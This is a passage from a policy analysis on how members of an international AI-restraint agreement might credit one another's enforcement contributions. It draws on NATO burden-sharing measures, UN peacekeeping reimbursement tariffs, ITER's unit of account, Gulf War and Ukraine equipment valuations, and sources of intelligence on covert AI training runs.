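Both sides would prefer to measure security itself. Becker calls a secure territory and population the "final" output of defence spending, and calls deployable forces and similar results intermediate. In the terms used here, security is the outcome. Becker says the final output has not varied, because no foreign power has invaded and occupied an ally in Europe or North America. Analysts therefore have no failures to compare with successes, and cannot tell from the record which kinds of spending or forces kept allies secure.

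The long peace may have lasted because the allies' conventional forces deterred an attack, because American nuclear weapons were enough on their own, or because the Soviet Union and later Russia never intended to attack. Even if everyone agreed that deterrence had worked, they could not divide the credit among the allies, because an adversary deciding whether to attack would have considered American submarines, Polish brigades and Dutch airfields together.

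This difficulty affects both sides of the debate. Becker assumes that moving towards 2 percent will make allies more secure, and he concedes that allies may never know whether the capabilities they measure make them safe. Advocates of output measures must make assumptions too. Deployability, for example, mattered greatly in Afghanistan, but a Polish brigade that could never leave Poland might deter an invasion of Poland just as well as one that could.

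Capability targets partly avoid the problem, which is why Lawrence prefers them to the GDP guideline. In 2023 the allies adopted regional defence plans, and planners now use those plans to work out which tasks each country must be able to perform. The planners' reasoning may be wrong, but other officers can dispute its assumptions and test parts of it in exercises, whereas the 2 percent figure has no comparable reasoning behind it.

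Without evidence about outcomes, each government can also defend the measure that suits it. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) describes how European allies answered American complaints by devising measures that made their own contributions look better. Schuette expects Washington to suspect the same motive behind any European proposal to replace the 2 percent guideline.

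### Combining inputs and outputs in an index

If no single measure is satisfactory, one response is to combine several. Mallory, Germanovich and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American policy institute, did this for the US defence department in *Burdensharing and Its Discontents*. Their Burdensharing Index combines inputs, such as spending on military equipment, with outputs that contribute to preparedness and deployments abroad, such as long-range air transport. They compared each ally's share of the total burden with its share of the allies' combined GDP, and used the index to estimate how efficiently each ally turns inputs into outputs.

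They concluded that the United States bears about 47 percent of the burden of collective defence in Europe and Asia. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the American armed forces, reported that the index covered 35 allies and that the United States accounted for 35 percent of their combined GDP. On these figures, the United States contributed about 1.6 times as much per dollar of GDP as the other allies.

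That is a smaller imbalance than spending alone suggests. In 2025 the United States spent $838 billion on defence at 2021 prices, 59 percent of the NATO total, while the other members spent about $571 billion. The comparison is loose because RAND's index also covers Asia and uses earlier data. But an index that counts forces as well as money is bound to favour the other allies in one respect, since they supply a greater share of the personnel and ground forces, although the United States supplies more of the air forces, naval forces and intelligence assets.

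The total therefore depends on how much weight each kind of force receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States supplies 60 percent of an alliance's air and naval forces and 35 percent of its ground forces. If both categories count equally, its share of the burden is 47.5 percent. If ground forces make up three-quarters of the index, its share falls to about 41 percent, and if they make up a quarter, it rises to about 54 percent. Any set of weights implies that more soldiers can make up for fewer aircraft, or the reverse, at some rate. That is often false in a war, since ground forces without air cover may achieve very little.

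Combining inputs with outputs also risks double counting. A transport aircraft could enter the total once when a government buys it and again when it is available to fly. Quality is even harder to include. Mallory and colleagues recommend surveying how well each ally's forces would be likely to fight, because budgets and equipment lists don't show this. They did not publish scores for individual countries, so an ally could not use the index to claim credit or contest its own result.

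*Beyond the Two Percent* (Canyon and Kolton, 2026) proposes an index for American officials who assess partners in the Indo-Pacific, and publishes its weights. Officials score each partner from 1 to 5 on six kinds of contribution and combine the results into a score out of 100. Military access, meaning use of a partner's bases, ports and airspace, has a weight of 20 percent in peacetime, 30 percent in a period of tension and 40 percent in a conflict. Intelligence sharing always has a weight of 5 percent. Export controls on technologies with military uses belong to a group of non-military contributions with a combined weight of 10 percent.

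Palau, a Pacific island state with about 18,000 people and no armed forces, gives the United States exclusive military access to its land, waters and airspace. A measure based on defence spending would miss this contribution. But Palau's score depends heavily on the choice of weights. The same contribution scores 43 under the peacetime weights and 59 under the conflict weights. The higher score reflects what the United States would need in a war, and another country might choose different weights.

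The index also penalizes unreliable access. The Philippines suspended an agreement on visiting American forces in 2020 and later reversed the decision, so Canyon and Kolton cut its access score by a fifth. They say this lowers its total in a period of tension by nine points, but their published weights give only six. The penalty is still useful because a promise of access is worth less if the government may withdraw it in a crisis. Canyon and Kolton acknowledge that governments familiar with the scoring could improve their visible indicators without becoming more reliable.

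### Who benefits from a contribution

An index can total what each state provides, but part of that may help only the state itself. Economists approach this problem through the idea of a public good, which one party can enjoy without leaving less for others and which its provider cannot withhold from them. Sandler and Murdoch's example is nuclear deterrence. If an adversary believes that an attack on any ally will bring retaliation, the same missiles protect fifteen allies as well as five. Conventional troops are less of a public good, because an army that guards one border leaves another more exposed. Other spending benefits only the country that pays for it. British forces in the Falkland Islands, for example, did little for the rest of NATO.

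These distinctions help predict who will contribute. If defence were a pure public good, small allies would have an incentive to spend little and rely on the large ones, as the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1966. Private benefits weaken that incentive, since a country that wants its own border guarded must help guard it. Sandler and Murdoch found no evidence that large allies carried a disproportionate share of the burden between 1990 and 1999, but expected the problem to return as NATO took on more tasks whose benefits everyone would share.

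Hildebrandt (1990), in *Measuring the Burden of Alliance Activities*, proposed a measure of burden that takes these benefits into account. A state's burden is S/(Y + R), where S is the part of its contribution that spills over to other members, Y is its national income, and R is the part of other members' contributions that spills over to it. The sum Y + R is the state's "full income".

A state with an income of 1,000 that contributes 20 has a burden of 20/1,000, or 2 percent, by the usual measure. Suppose that 12 of the 20 benefits other members, 8 serves only the state itself, and the state receives 30 from the others' efforts. Its burden on Hildebrandt's measure is then 12/1,030, or about 1.2 percent. The table compares this state with three others, all with invented figures.

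| State | Income | Contribution | Part that benefits others | Received from others | Usual measure | Hildebrandt's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state above | 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 30 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| One that mostly protects itself | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 30 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| One whose whole contribution benefits others | 1,000 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| A small state | 100 | 2 | 1.2 | 30 | 2.0% | 0.9% |

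The state that spends 12 bears the same burden as the state that spends 20 because both provide the same amount to others. What a state receives makes little difference if its economy is large, but a good deal of difference to the small state, whose full income is 30 percent higher than its national income.

The measure treats the 30 that a state receives as income, even if that state would never have chosen to spend so much on protection. A government that thought its allies were exaggerating the threat could fairly object to being called richer because of their spending. Someone also has to estimate how much of each contribution spills over. Hildebrandt discusses such estimates, but a burden-sharing scheme would need one for each service, not just one for a whole defence budget. Every contributor would have a reason to argue that its own work mainly helped others.

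Hildebrandt's measure also does not show whether a contribution is additional, meaning that the state would not have made it without credit. The measure separates what benefits others from what benefits the state itself, but a state may do something that benefits everyone for purely selfish reasons. The United States would probably keep nuclear weapons even if it had no allies to protect. The size of the private benefit is still useful evidence, because a state that gains a great deal from its own effort is more likely to make it without credit. Credit would therefore do the most good for work that helps others but brings the contributor little benefit.

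### What carries over to AI enforcement

Members of a restraint agreement could easily copy NATO's spending guideline. Each could promise a fixed share of GDP for enforcement, under a common definition, and publish the results. This would set a minimum for states that might otherwise do nothing. But spending would reflect the value of a contribution much less closely than it does in NATO. The Netherlands might seem to lag behind because refusing an export licence costs so little. Daniels and Hicks suggest counting the trade that allies give up when they impose sanctions. A similar rule could count lost sales of machines and chips, but it would still measure the seller's cost rather than the value to other members.

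NATO's capability targets look more promising. Members of an AI agreement could start with a plausible violation, such as a covert training run on 10,000 chips, work out which abilities they would need, and assign those to particular states. One state might have to keep a team of inspectors ready to leave within 24 hours, and another might have to trace a shipment of chips through its ports. Members could test both with unannounced drills. As with the test-ban treaty's list of stations, a state would earn credit for a task that the members had agreed they needed. They would probably also need NATO's rule that a state can refuse a task only if another member supports the refusal.

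Other parts of the NATO model depend on trust that a restraint agreement would lack. Allies can share their defence plans because they expect to fight on the same side. The United States and China would be reluctant to reveal how well they could find each other's hidden data centres, since each could use the information to hide its own. They would also struggle to agree on the weights in an index. Canyon and Kolton can choose weights that suit Washington because only Washington will use the scores. Members of a restraint agreement would have to fix the weights beforehand, or each would press for new ones that favoured what it already did.

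Members of an agreement to restrain AI would also be policing one another, whereas NATO allies spend on defence against outside threats. A state could spend generously on inspectors and customs officers while secretly carrying out a training run that the agreement prohibits. No amount of credit for enforcement should therefore excuse a violation or reduce a state's exposure to inspection.

Private benefits would complicate the accounts further. If a prohibited AI system would endanger everyone, preventing its development is close to a pure public good, and states outside the agreement would benefit too. The theory predicts that large states will do most of the work and small ones will be tempted to rely on them. The MIRI draft's plan to have the United States and China pay the initial budget fits that prediction. But chip controls can also protect a country's commercial and military lead,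 as current American controls do. Under Hildebrandt's approach, the United States could count only the part of such controls that benefited other members, and China might say this part was very small.

Outcomes would be even harder to observe under a restraint agreement than in NATO. The allies would notice an invasion, so they at least know that their territory is secure. Members of a restraint agreement could not be sure that no prohibited training had taken place, because a successful covert run would leave the same public record as no run. Enforcement would also often succeed without members knowing. A government that abandoned its plans for fear of discovery would have no reason to admit it, and an intelligence service that uncovered a plan might keep quiet to protect its source. Even visible results, such as chip seizures, can mislead.

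The problem is worse because violations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under strong enforcement the chance that someone attempts a covert training run is 1 percent each year, and the chance of catching it is 90 percent. Under weak enforcement, the chance of an attempt is 9 percent and the chance of catching it is 10 percent. Both systems then have a 0.9 percent chance of detecting a run in any year, and about a 91 percent chance of going ten years without detecting one. But the yearly chance of an undetected run is 0.1 percent under strong enforcement and 8.1 percent under weak enforcement. The members could not tell from a decade without a detected violation which system they had, let alone which of them deserved credit for it.

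Members could learn more by staging violations. One member could hide a harmless cluster of 1,000 chips, with the technical body's knowledge, and the others could try to find it. This would measure how well they can detect a hidden site, although a government hiding a real violation would probably try harder and spend more.

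## Putting a value on equipment, staff and services

Members of a restraint agreement who want a particular contribution still have to decide how much credit it earns. Few in-kind contributions have an obvious price, and a government can usually value the same equipment in several defensible ways. These valuations may differ by a factor of three or more, so a state's credit can depend more on the method chosen than on how much help the state gives.

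### Five values for the same equipment

Suppose a state gives the technical body 500 devices for monitoring AI chips. It bought them for $10,000 each, they are halfway through their working life, and new ones would now cost $16,000 each. The table also lists a second-hand price of $7,000 and a fixed tariff of $9,000. All these figures are invented.

| Basis | Value of one device | Credit for 500 |
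|---|---|---|
| Actual cost (what the state paid) | $10,000 | $5.0 million |
| Book value (what it paid, less depreciation) | $5,000 | $2.5 million |
| Replacement cost (a new device today) | $16,000 | $8.0 million |
| Market price (a used device today) | $7,000 | $3.5 million |
| Fixed tariff (a price agreed in advance) | $9,000 | $4.5 million |

Valuing contributions at actual cost is easy to document with invoices and ensures that no state profits from contributing. But it favours states with high costs and rewards spending. A government that paid a domestic firm $15,000 for a device that others bought for $10,000 would earn 50% more credit. Under the test-ban treaty, a maximum sum is approved before the work starts, which limits this problem.

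Book value favours the other members, who get working equipment in return for little credit. A device that has outlived its expected life has a book value of zero even if it works perfectly, so its owner has little reason to contribute it. Book value also depends on an accountant's guess about how long the device will last. If these devices are four years old, their book value is $2.5 million if the accountant expects them to last eight years, but only $1 million if the accountant expects five.

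Replacement cost favours states with ageing stocks and encourages them to offload them. It fairly measures what a state gives up if the state must buy new devices to do the work of the old ones. If the state was about to scrap the old devices, it gives up almost nothing but is still credited with $8 million. The members could instead multiply today's price by the share of working life that remains, which would give $4 million.

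Market price is probably the best guide to what a gift of used monitoring devices saves the technical body, which could otherwise have bought them itself. It favours no particular kind of contributor, provided a real market exists. Few people trade in second-hand monitoring devices, though, and the agreement could distort the price. If every member had to install them, the price would rise, and states that had stockpiled early would earn extra credit.

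A fixed tariff favours whoever can supply the service cheaply. It rewards cutting corners as well as efficiency, so the members would need a minimum standard and a way to test for it. They would also have to limit quantities. At a tariff of $9,000, a state that could buy devices for $6,000 would gladly supply thousands more than anyone needed, while a state that had to pay $12,000 would supply none.

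### Two equally able inspectors

The difference between actual cost and a tariff is clearest for staff, because salaries vary widely between countries. Suppose two inspectors do the same work equally well, but one is paid $40,000 a year and the other $160,000. If credit follows actual cost, the second inspector's government earns four times as much credit. To earn $1.6 million of credit, the first government would have to send 40 inspectors for a year, and the second would have to send 10.

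With a tariff of $100,000 per inspector-year, each state would have to supply 16 inspector-years, which would cost the low-wage state $640,000 and the high-wage state $2.56 million. The high-wage state would do better to pay $1.6 million in cash instead, if the rules allowed it. A tariff therefore tends to lead poorer states to supply people and richer ones to supply money. This makes the common effort cheaper, and the tariff gives a poor state the same recognition as a rich one for the same work.

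Choosing all the inspectors by cost would be a mistake, however. The MIRI draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve certain training runs, and neither government would accept a cheaper substitute from a third country. Each government could pay for its own team, and the tariff could cover inspectors whose nationality matters less.

The tariff is also fair only if the inspectors are equally able. Candreva and Kaczorowski (2025), in *International Burden Sharing in Alliances & Coalitions*, set military students an exercise about five fictional countries planning a joint operation. The exercise first values every soldier at $200,000, whichever country provides them. It then adjusts for differences in training and equipment, valuing a soldier from the strongest country at $300,000 and one from the weakest at $100,000. A contingent of 1,000 from the weakest country falls in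 value from $200 million to $100 million, although the contingent itself has not changed. Members of a restraint agreement could avoid ranking one another's nationals by testing each inspector and setting a separate rate for each grade.

### The United Nations' rates for peacekeepers

The United Nations has long experience with tariffs because it has no army. Governments lend it soldiers, police and equipment, and it reimburses them in cash from the assessed contributions that all members owe. A country that lends troops gets no credit towards its own assessment and must pay it in full, but the UN still has to put a price on the help.

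From July 2022 the United Nations paid all countries the same rate, $1,448 a month, for each member of a contingent they sent, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 29th plenary meeting* (2026), a record of a session of the General Assembly's budget committee. Officials told the committee about a new survey of ten countries, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Uruguay. The ten had together supplied 56 percent of the personnel in formed units over three years. Their average monthly cost per person, weighted by the number of people each country sent, was $1,474.68, which is 1.8 percent above the existing rate.

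The survey covered allowances, personal kit, medical expenses before deployment, transport within the home country and training specific to UN missions, but not ordinary salaries. The rate therefore roughly reflects the cost of sending a soldier abroad and excludes the cost of an army the country would have maintained anyway. Excluding salaries is a simple way to handle additionality, and it also removes much of the difference between countries, because salaries vary the most.

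Only one of the ten is a high-income country, so the average mainly reflects costs in poorer countries. Richer countries probably lose money on every soldier they send.

Member states decide the rate, informed by the survey. In an earlier round, VOA reported, developing countries asked for $1,763 a month while Western donors wanted a smaller increase, and peacekeeping budgets remained unsettled for three days before the two sides agreed on $1,332. The latest round went more smoothly, with the committee adopting an updated single rate without a vote on 30 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 33rd plenary meeting*. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* does not give the new amount.

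Equipment has its own tariff, which the General Assembly introduced in 1996. Under the United Nations' *2014 COE Manual* (2014), a country can supply a vehicle on a wet lease and maintain it itself, or on a dry lease, which leaves maintenance to the UN and earns a lower rate. The United Nations (2025) pays only for equipment that works and that both sides listed in a memorandum beforehand. Its staff therefore inspect the equipment when it arrives, compare it with the list and check it again during the mission. If a country promised eight trucks and sends ten, the UN does not pay for the extra two, nor for any truck that will not start.

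Checking that equipment works is a weak test, because a truck can pass inspection and then sit unused for months while its owner collects the monthly rate. In 2026 the working group that reviews the tariff recommended paying for most support vehicles and generators according to how much the mission uses them. An official called this the first major revision of the system in 30 years (UN Transcripts, *Fifth Committee, 30th plenary meeting*, 2026). The group also recommended remote monitoring of generators and a trial of tracking devices for vehicles, because the UN has to measure use to pay for it.

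The United Nations' *Rates of Reimbursement* (2026) records that the same group raised the rates for major equipment and for the supplies and services that contingents provide for themselves by 1.58 percent. It had cost data from 30 countries. The increase will add $10.76 million a year, which implies that these rates govern about $680 million of annual payments. In 2020, however, the United Nations reported that the group could not agree on a review of the rates in the ten working days it had, though it settled 48 other recommendations.

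New technology is harder to price. When an item has no standard rate, officials and the contributing country negotiate one. These negotiations delay deployment, according to a United Nations (2025) proposal. Another United Nations (2025) paper explains that officials reuse the rate from an earlier negotiation over similar equipment if there was one, and otherwise extrapolate from the nearest item on the standard list. Counter-drone systems entered the list only in the 2026 review, several years after small drones had become common on battlefields.

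The UN's system also depends on having cash. At the end of April 2026, members owed $3.5 billion in peacekeeping assessments. The UN had paid what it owed for troops, but it had delayed payments for equipment and owed $483 million for active missions. Countries that had supplied vehicles and generators were in effect lending money to cover other members' arrears. Under the MIRI draft, most parties would owe no assessed contributions, so any financial return for their help would also have to come in cash, and they would run the same risk of late payment.

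### Fixed credit values at ITER

Peacekeeping rates suit things that many countries can supply, such as trucks. Expensive items that only one member will build need a different method. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in southern France. Members provide most of its components in kind. They sign contracts with their own companies and research organisations and deliver the finished parts, as Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* explains.

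ITER's members measure their contributions in the ITER Unit of Account, a currency used only for this purpose. According to ITER, they created it to provide a stable base over many years and to divide the value of in-kind work fairly, despite changes in exchange rates, wages and material prices. Each component has a procurement arrangement with a value in these units, and the member that delivers the component receives that value in credit, however much it spends.

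In an example with invented figures, a magnet has a credit value equivalent to $100 million. A member earns that full credit whether it builds the magnet for $80 million or its contractor runs over budget and charges $150 million. In the second case, the member has to cover the extra $50 million itself. Fixed credit gives each government a strong reason to control its costs, which it would not have if the project credited actual spending. It also gives contractors a reason to skimp, so the project has to check the parts carefully before accepting them.

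ITER adjusts the values every year for refinements to the arrangements and for extra work caused by changes to the project. This is sensible, because a member should not have to pay when the project changes the design, but members can then argue about whether a cost increase came from a design change or from their own contractor. ITER's council can also update the members' overall contributions, but only by unanimous decision.

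This system lets the members divide the work without knowing what it costs. The European Union once estimated its share of construction at €6.6 billion, but ITER says the value of the other members' contributions depends on manufacturing costs in their own countries. Taxpayers may reasonably dislike this, but it could be an advantage for a restraint agreement, because a government could earn credit for building secure equipment without showing rivals its security budget.

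ITER's method would suit the neutral data centre described earlier, which rival states would build together, because such a building has no market price. The members could agree on a value for each part before work began and give credit as each part passed its tests. They might find it harder than ITER's members did to agree on who should build what. At ITER, a government may want to make a component because its industry will learn from the work. Here, a government might also want to make one because it could build in a hidden way to spy on the others.

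### Pricing help after the event in the Gulf War

The UN and ITER fix their prices before the help arrives, but after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States valued its allies' contributions only after accepting them. By 30 September 1991 foreign governments had given it $48.7 billion, of which $5.6 billion, or about 11 percent, was in kind, according to *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), an audit by GAO, the agency that checks US government spending for Congress. The table shows the audit's figures for the six main contributors.

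| Contributor | Cash ($ million) | In kind ($ million) | Share in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10,052 | 3,876 | 28% |
| Kuwait | 13,890 | 37 | 0.3% |
| Japan | 9,416 | 571 | 6% |
| Germany | 5,772 | 782 | 12% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,870 | 218 | 5% |
| South Korea | 150 | 69 | 32% |

Saudi Arabia provided about 70 percent of all the in-kind support, because American forces were based there and needed local supplies and services. Kuwait was under occupation for most of the crisis and could offer little except money.

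American officials generally relied on the contributing countries for cost data, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991). Without such data, they estimated the value from what local suppliers told them, prices in earlier American contracts or standard American cost factors. A local supplier's quotation is a market price, possibly inflated by the arrival of a large foreign army, while a standard American cost factor estimates what the help would have cost the Americans to provide themselves. The official total of $5.6 billion therefore combined several kinds of value.

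A spot check by GAO found both overcounts and undercounts. The Pentagon had overstated the value of certain German vehicles by about $44 million. The US Army had listed $9.5 million of refrigerator vans as an allied contribution although an American command had paid for them, and the Marine Corps had left out $432,000 of medical support and water from Saudi Arabia. The Pentagon corrected these figures. The errors were small compared with the total, but a spot check cannot establish how many similar errors it missed.

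The errors mattered little because the allies gave nearly nine-tenths of their support in cash. In a restraint agreement the proportions could easily be reversed, and members would be less willing than wartime partners to overlook a doubtful estimate. Cash had problems too, since a fall in the yen reduced the dollar value of Japan's 1991 pledge from $9 billion to about $8.5 billion. ITER's private currency prevents this sort of change.

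### How new accounting freed $6.2 billion of arms for Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent weapons from its own stocks. The president can do this quickly under a law called Presidential Drawdown Authority, but Congress limits the total value sent each year. It raised the limit from $100 million to $11 billion for the 2022 fiscal year and $14.5 billion for 2023. To stay within the limit, the Pentagon had to put a value on every missile and truck it sent.

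At first the Pentagon's departments valued the arms they sent to Ukraine at replacement cost. In March 2023 the Pentagon's comptroller told them to stop, because in the comptroller's view the law required something closer to the items' value when they left the warehouse. The departments were to use book value for equipment such as vehicles. For ammunition and spare parts they could use other methods, including the average price paid for the stock. GAO's *Ukraine Assistance* (2024) reports that the Pentagon recalculated and found it had overvalued what it had sent by $6.2 billion, about a quarter of the $25.6 billion cumulative limit cited by the DoD Office of Inspector General. Although the arms already delivered were the same, the United States could now send $6.2 billion more. A later review found a further $2 billion in overstatements, which, as The Japan Times (2024) reported, again made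 room for more arms.

GAO describes a cargo truck that the government bought in 2012 for $403,494. Depending on the valuation method, the truck was worth between zero and $497,562. In another case, a department valued ten vehicles at $7.05 million although their book value was zero. Officials defended this by pointing out that if old equipment counted for nothing, they could in theory send an unlimited amount, which Congress could hardly have intended.

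Pentagon officials told GAO that the right method depended on the purpose of the limit, which the law does not state. If Congress wanted to track the cost of restocking, replacement cost made sense. If it wanted to tell taxpayers what the arms were worth, fair market value might be better. Book value served neither purpose well. By February 2025 the Pentagon had plans for all of its $45.8 billion in replacement funding, and GAO reported that the Pentagon would need more to replace some of what it had sent.

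The same reasoning applies to credit. If the members want to compensate a state for its sacrifice, they should credit equipment it will have to replace at replacement cost, and give little or no credit for equipment it was about to scrap. If they want to reward help according to its usefulness, they should credit what the technical body would otherwise have paid. For the 500 monitoring devices, that would probably be the second-hand price, or the $4 million obtained by adjusting the price of new devices for wear. Book value suits neither purpose well, although it would be the easiest figure to take from a government's accounts.

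The Pentagon could send more if it valued its arms low, but a state seeking credit would have an incentive to value its equipment high, and might do so deliberately. A government could even report a low value to its own parliament and a high one to the other members. Asking for the domestic accounts alongside each claim would expose the difference, though some governments would refuse to provide them.

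Averages created another problem. The US Army did not know in advance which vehicles it would send, so it valued every vehicle at the average book value for its type. For one type of armoured vehicle the average was $461,000, although individual values ranged from zero to about $1.3 million and 37 percent were zero. Using averages let the Army keep up with a new shipment roughly every two weeks, but a contributor that was credited with the average for every vehicle would be tempted to give away its worst ones. A fixed tariff creates the same temptation, which is why the UN has to inspect equipment when it arrives.

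Even well-staffed accounting departments struggled with these rules. GAO estimated that about 12 percent of the items had been valued by methods that broke the Pentagon's own guidance. It could not verify the reported value of about 61 percent, usually because the figure did not match the supporting documents. These problems arose within one government that could order its departments to produce their records. A technical body could not order its members to do that, which is a strong argument for a tariff that requires the body only to count what arrives and test whether it works.

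### AI contributions that suit a tariff

A tariff works best for contributions that come in easily counted units and are roughly interchangeable, whoever supplies them. Inspectors' working days fit this description fairly well. The technical body could credit only the days it had requested, at a rate for each grade of inspector, so that a state could not earn more credit by sending a larger team than the visit required.

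The rate for lent experts would probably have to include salaries, unlike the UN's. An infantry battalion can spare a company for a year, but a government may have only a few engineers who can tell whether someone has tampered with an AI chip, and lending one of them delays a laboratory's work at home. If the rate covered only flights and allowances, employers would send the people they needed least.

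Monitoring devices also suit a tariff, especially if the members copy the UN's leases and give credit for each month of working service. If a device lasts eight years and a new one costs $16,000, a month of service costs about $167. At that rate the 500 half-used devices would earn $4 million in credit if they all worked for another four years, and $2 million if they all failed after two. The members would not need to agree on the devices' condition at the start, because a state that gave worn-out ones would earn less credit.

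Monitoring devices would be harder to check on arrival than trucks. A device could work perfectly and still send the host's secrets to the country that made it, or ignore chips that its maker wanted to hide, so inspectors from rival states would want to take some apart. The supplier could send 550 devices for every 500 needed and let the inspectors choose 50 to destroy. If those 50 were clean, the supplier would get credit for the whole batch.

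Laboratory work can have a tariff too, preferably for each completed test, since an hourly rate would reward slow laboratories. The technical body could check accuracy by mixing in samples whose results it already knew. A laboratory that got them wrong would lose its credit for that batch.

These rates would need more frequent revision than the UN's, which come up for review every three years for equipment and every four for personnel. Remote monitoring of chips is still at an early stage, so the price of a device could fall sharply within a few years. If the rate stayed at $9,000 while the cost fell to $4,000, a supplier would gain $5,000 on each device. An annual review and a limit on how many devices the technical body accepted would help. The negotiations would probably resemble those over peacekeepers' pay. The United States and China, as the paying members, would want low rates, and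 the states supplying inspectors and equipment would want high ones.

Other contributions have no comparable unit. When a state voluntarily opens a site, the visit may settle a serious doubt or reveal only an empty warehouse, and the hours inspectors spend there are a poor measure of its value. A government that refuses an export licence can estimate the lost sales, but two refusals with the same lost sales may have very different effects on a foreign AI project. Intelligence is perhaps the least suited to a standard unit, because one report about a hidden data centre could be worth more than a thousand others. If every report earned the same credit, intelligence services would have a reason to pass on every rumour they heard.

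## Intelligence on covert training runs

Intelligence is hard to price partly because it ranges from a satellite photograph that anyone can buy to a conversation with an engineer who is risking prison. Its forms differ in what they can prove, what they cost and how easily another member could check them, so a crediting scheme can't treat them alike.

### What each source can show

Commercial satellite images are the easiest form of intelligence to value as a contribution because they have a market price. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and some older or coarser images are free. The images can show a large data centre's main halls, cooling equipment, substations and generators, and a series of them shows the pace of construction. At two sites,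 in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images did not always match what the companies had announced.

Satellite photographs do not show the chips inside a building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres, says on its website that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group's explanation that AI companies rent computing from other firms, sometimes under secret arrangements.

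Electricity records can show that a building draws a lot of power steadily, day and night, which most commercial buildings don't do. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also show this pattern. Getting the records usually requires a utility's cooperation, so they are more useful for checking a known site than for searching an unfriendly country.

Finer measurements reveal more about what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites earlier research in which a sensor clamped to a chip's power cables distinguished training from other workloads with 97 percent accuracy. Inspectors will rarely get that close, so the paper tests a meter for the whole facility, which can detect the regular rhythm of training steps. Other workloads with a similar rhythm also set it off. The paper uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which means that checking 1,000 innocent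 facilities once each would produce about one false alarm.

Sales and company records are more useful for identifying who owns AI chips than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15 percent of the total. They think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That estimate is useful to members as a measure of how many chips to look for, but it doesn't help locate them.

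A real purchase can also serve a different purpose from the one suspected. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors investigated Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that might have served in centrifuges for enriching uranium. Iraq had tried to buy the tubes, but according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, extensive investigation found no evidence that it wanted them for anything except copying a rocket.

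People who work on an AI project can explain what a building is for, and large projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. Builders, suppliers and maintenance staff would add to those numbers. But the models are several years old, and Baker and colleagues think projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

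Some of these people might come forward if members made it safe and worthwhile. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and its findings favour rewards, legal protection, anonymous reporting, advice for people who are still deciding, and an office with enough staff. But the study covers people who spoke up, so it can't show how many kept quiet, and exposing an employer differs from exposing a secret government project. Rewards also tempt people to invent allegations. Baker and colleagues would pay only when someone can confirm the allegation independently.

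A state contributes when it offers whistleblowers asylum or pays for the office that receives their reports, and members could credit either at what the state spent on it. The reports themselves aren't a contribution from any state.

Harack and colleagues think a government can learn broadly what another is doing without its cooperation, such as how it is investing in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn what the computers are doing. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if the tracking worked, members would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.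 Intelligence would then be most valuable in the first years, so a scheme that credited it equally every year would give it too little credit early and too much later.

### Tips of unknown origin

Intelligence services usually hide how they know things, so the agreement's technical body would receive a tip without knowing its source and would learn the tip's value only after acting on it. An engineer who attends a project's meetings is a far better source than somebody repeating gossip, but revealing which of the two supplied the tip could get the engineer arrested.

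The IAEA has dealt with intelligence from states for decades. Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes how the agency handles information that one state volunteers about another. Such information is a very small part of what the agency receives, which includes about 700,000 entries a year from states' own nuclear accounts. Staff compare it with everything else they know. If a question remains, they always raise it first with the state concerned. After such checks, the agency has judged some tips accurate and others "lacking in credibility".

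The best-known bad tip concerned uranium from Niger. Several states gave the IAEA documents indicating that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) states that the documents were forgeries, and that outside experts agreed. It adds that this did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

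A declassified CIA memo explains how one of those states got the documents. *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) says that a foreign government gave them to the United States, which passed them to the IAEA at the IAEA's request and "expressed concern about their veracity". The CIA wrote this four days after the IAEA told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic, so the CIA had a motive to stress its earlier doubts.

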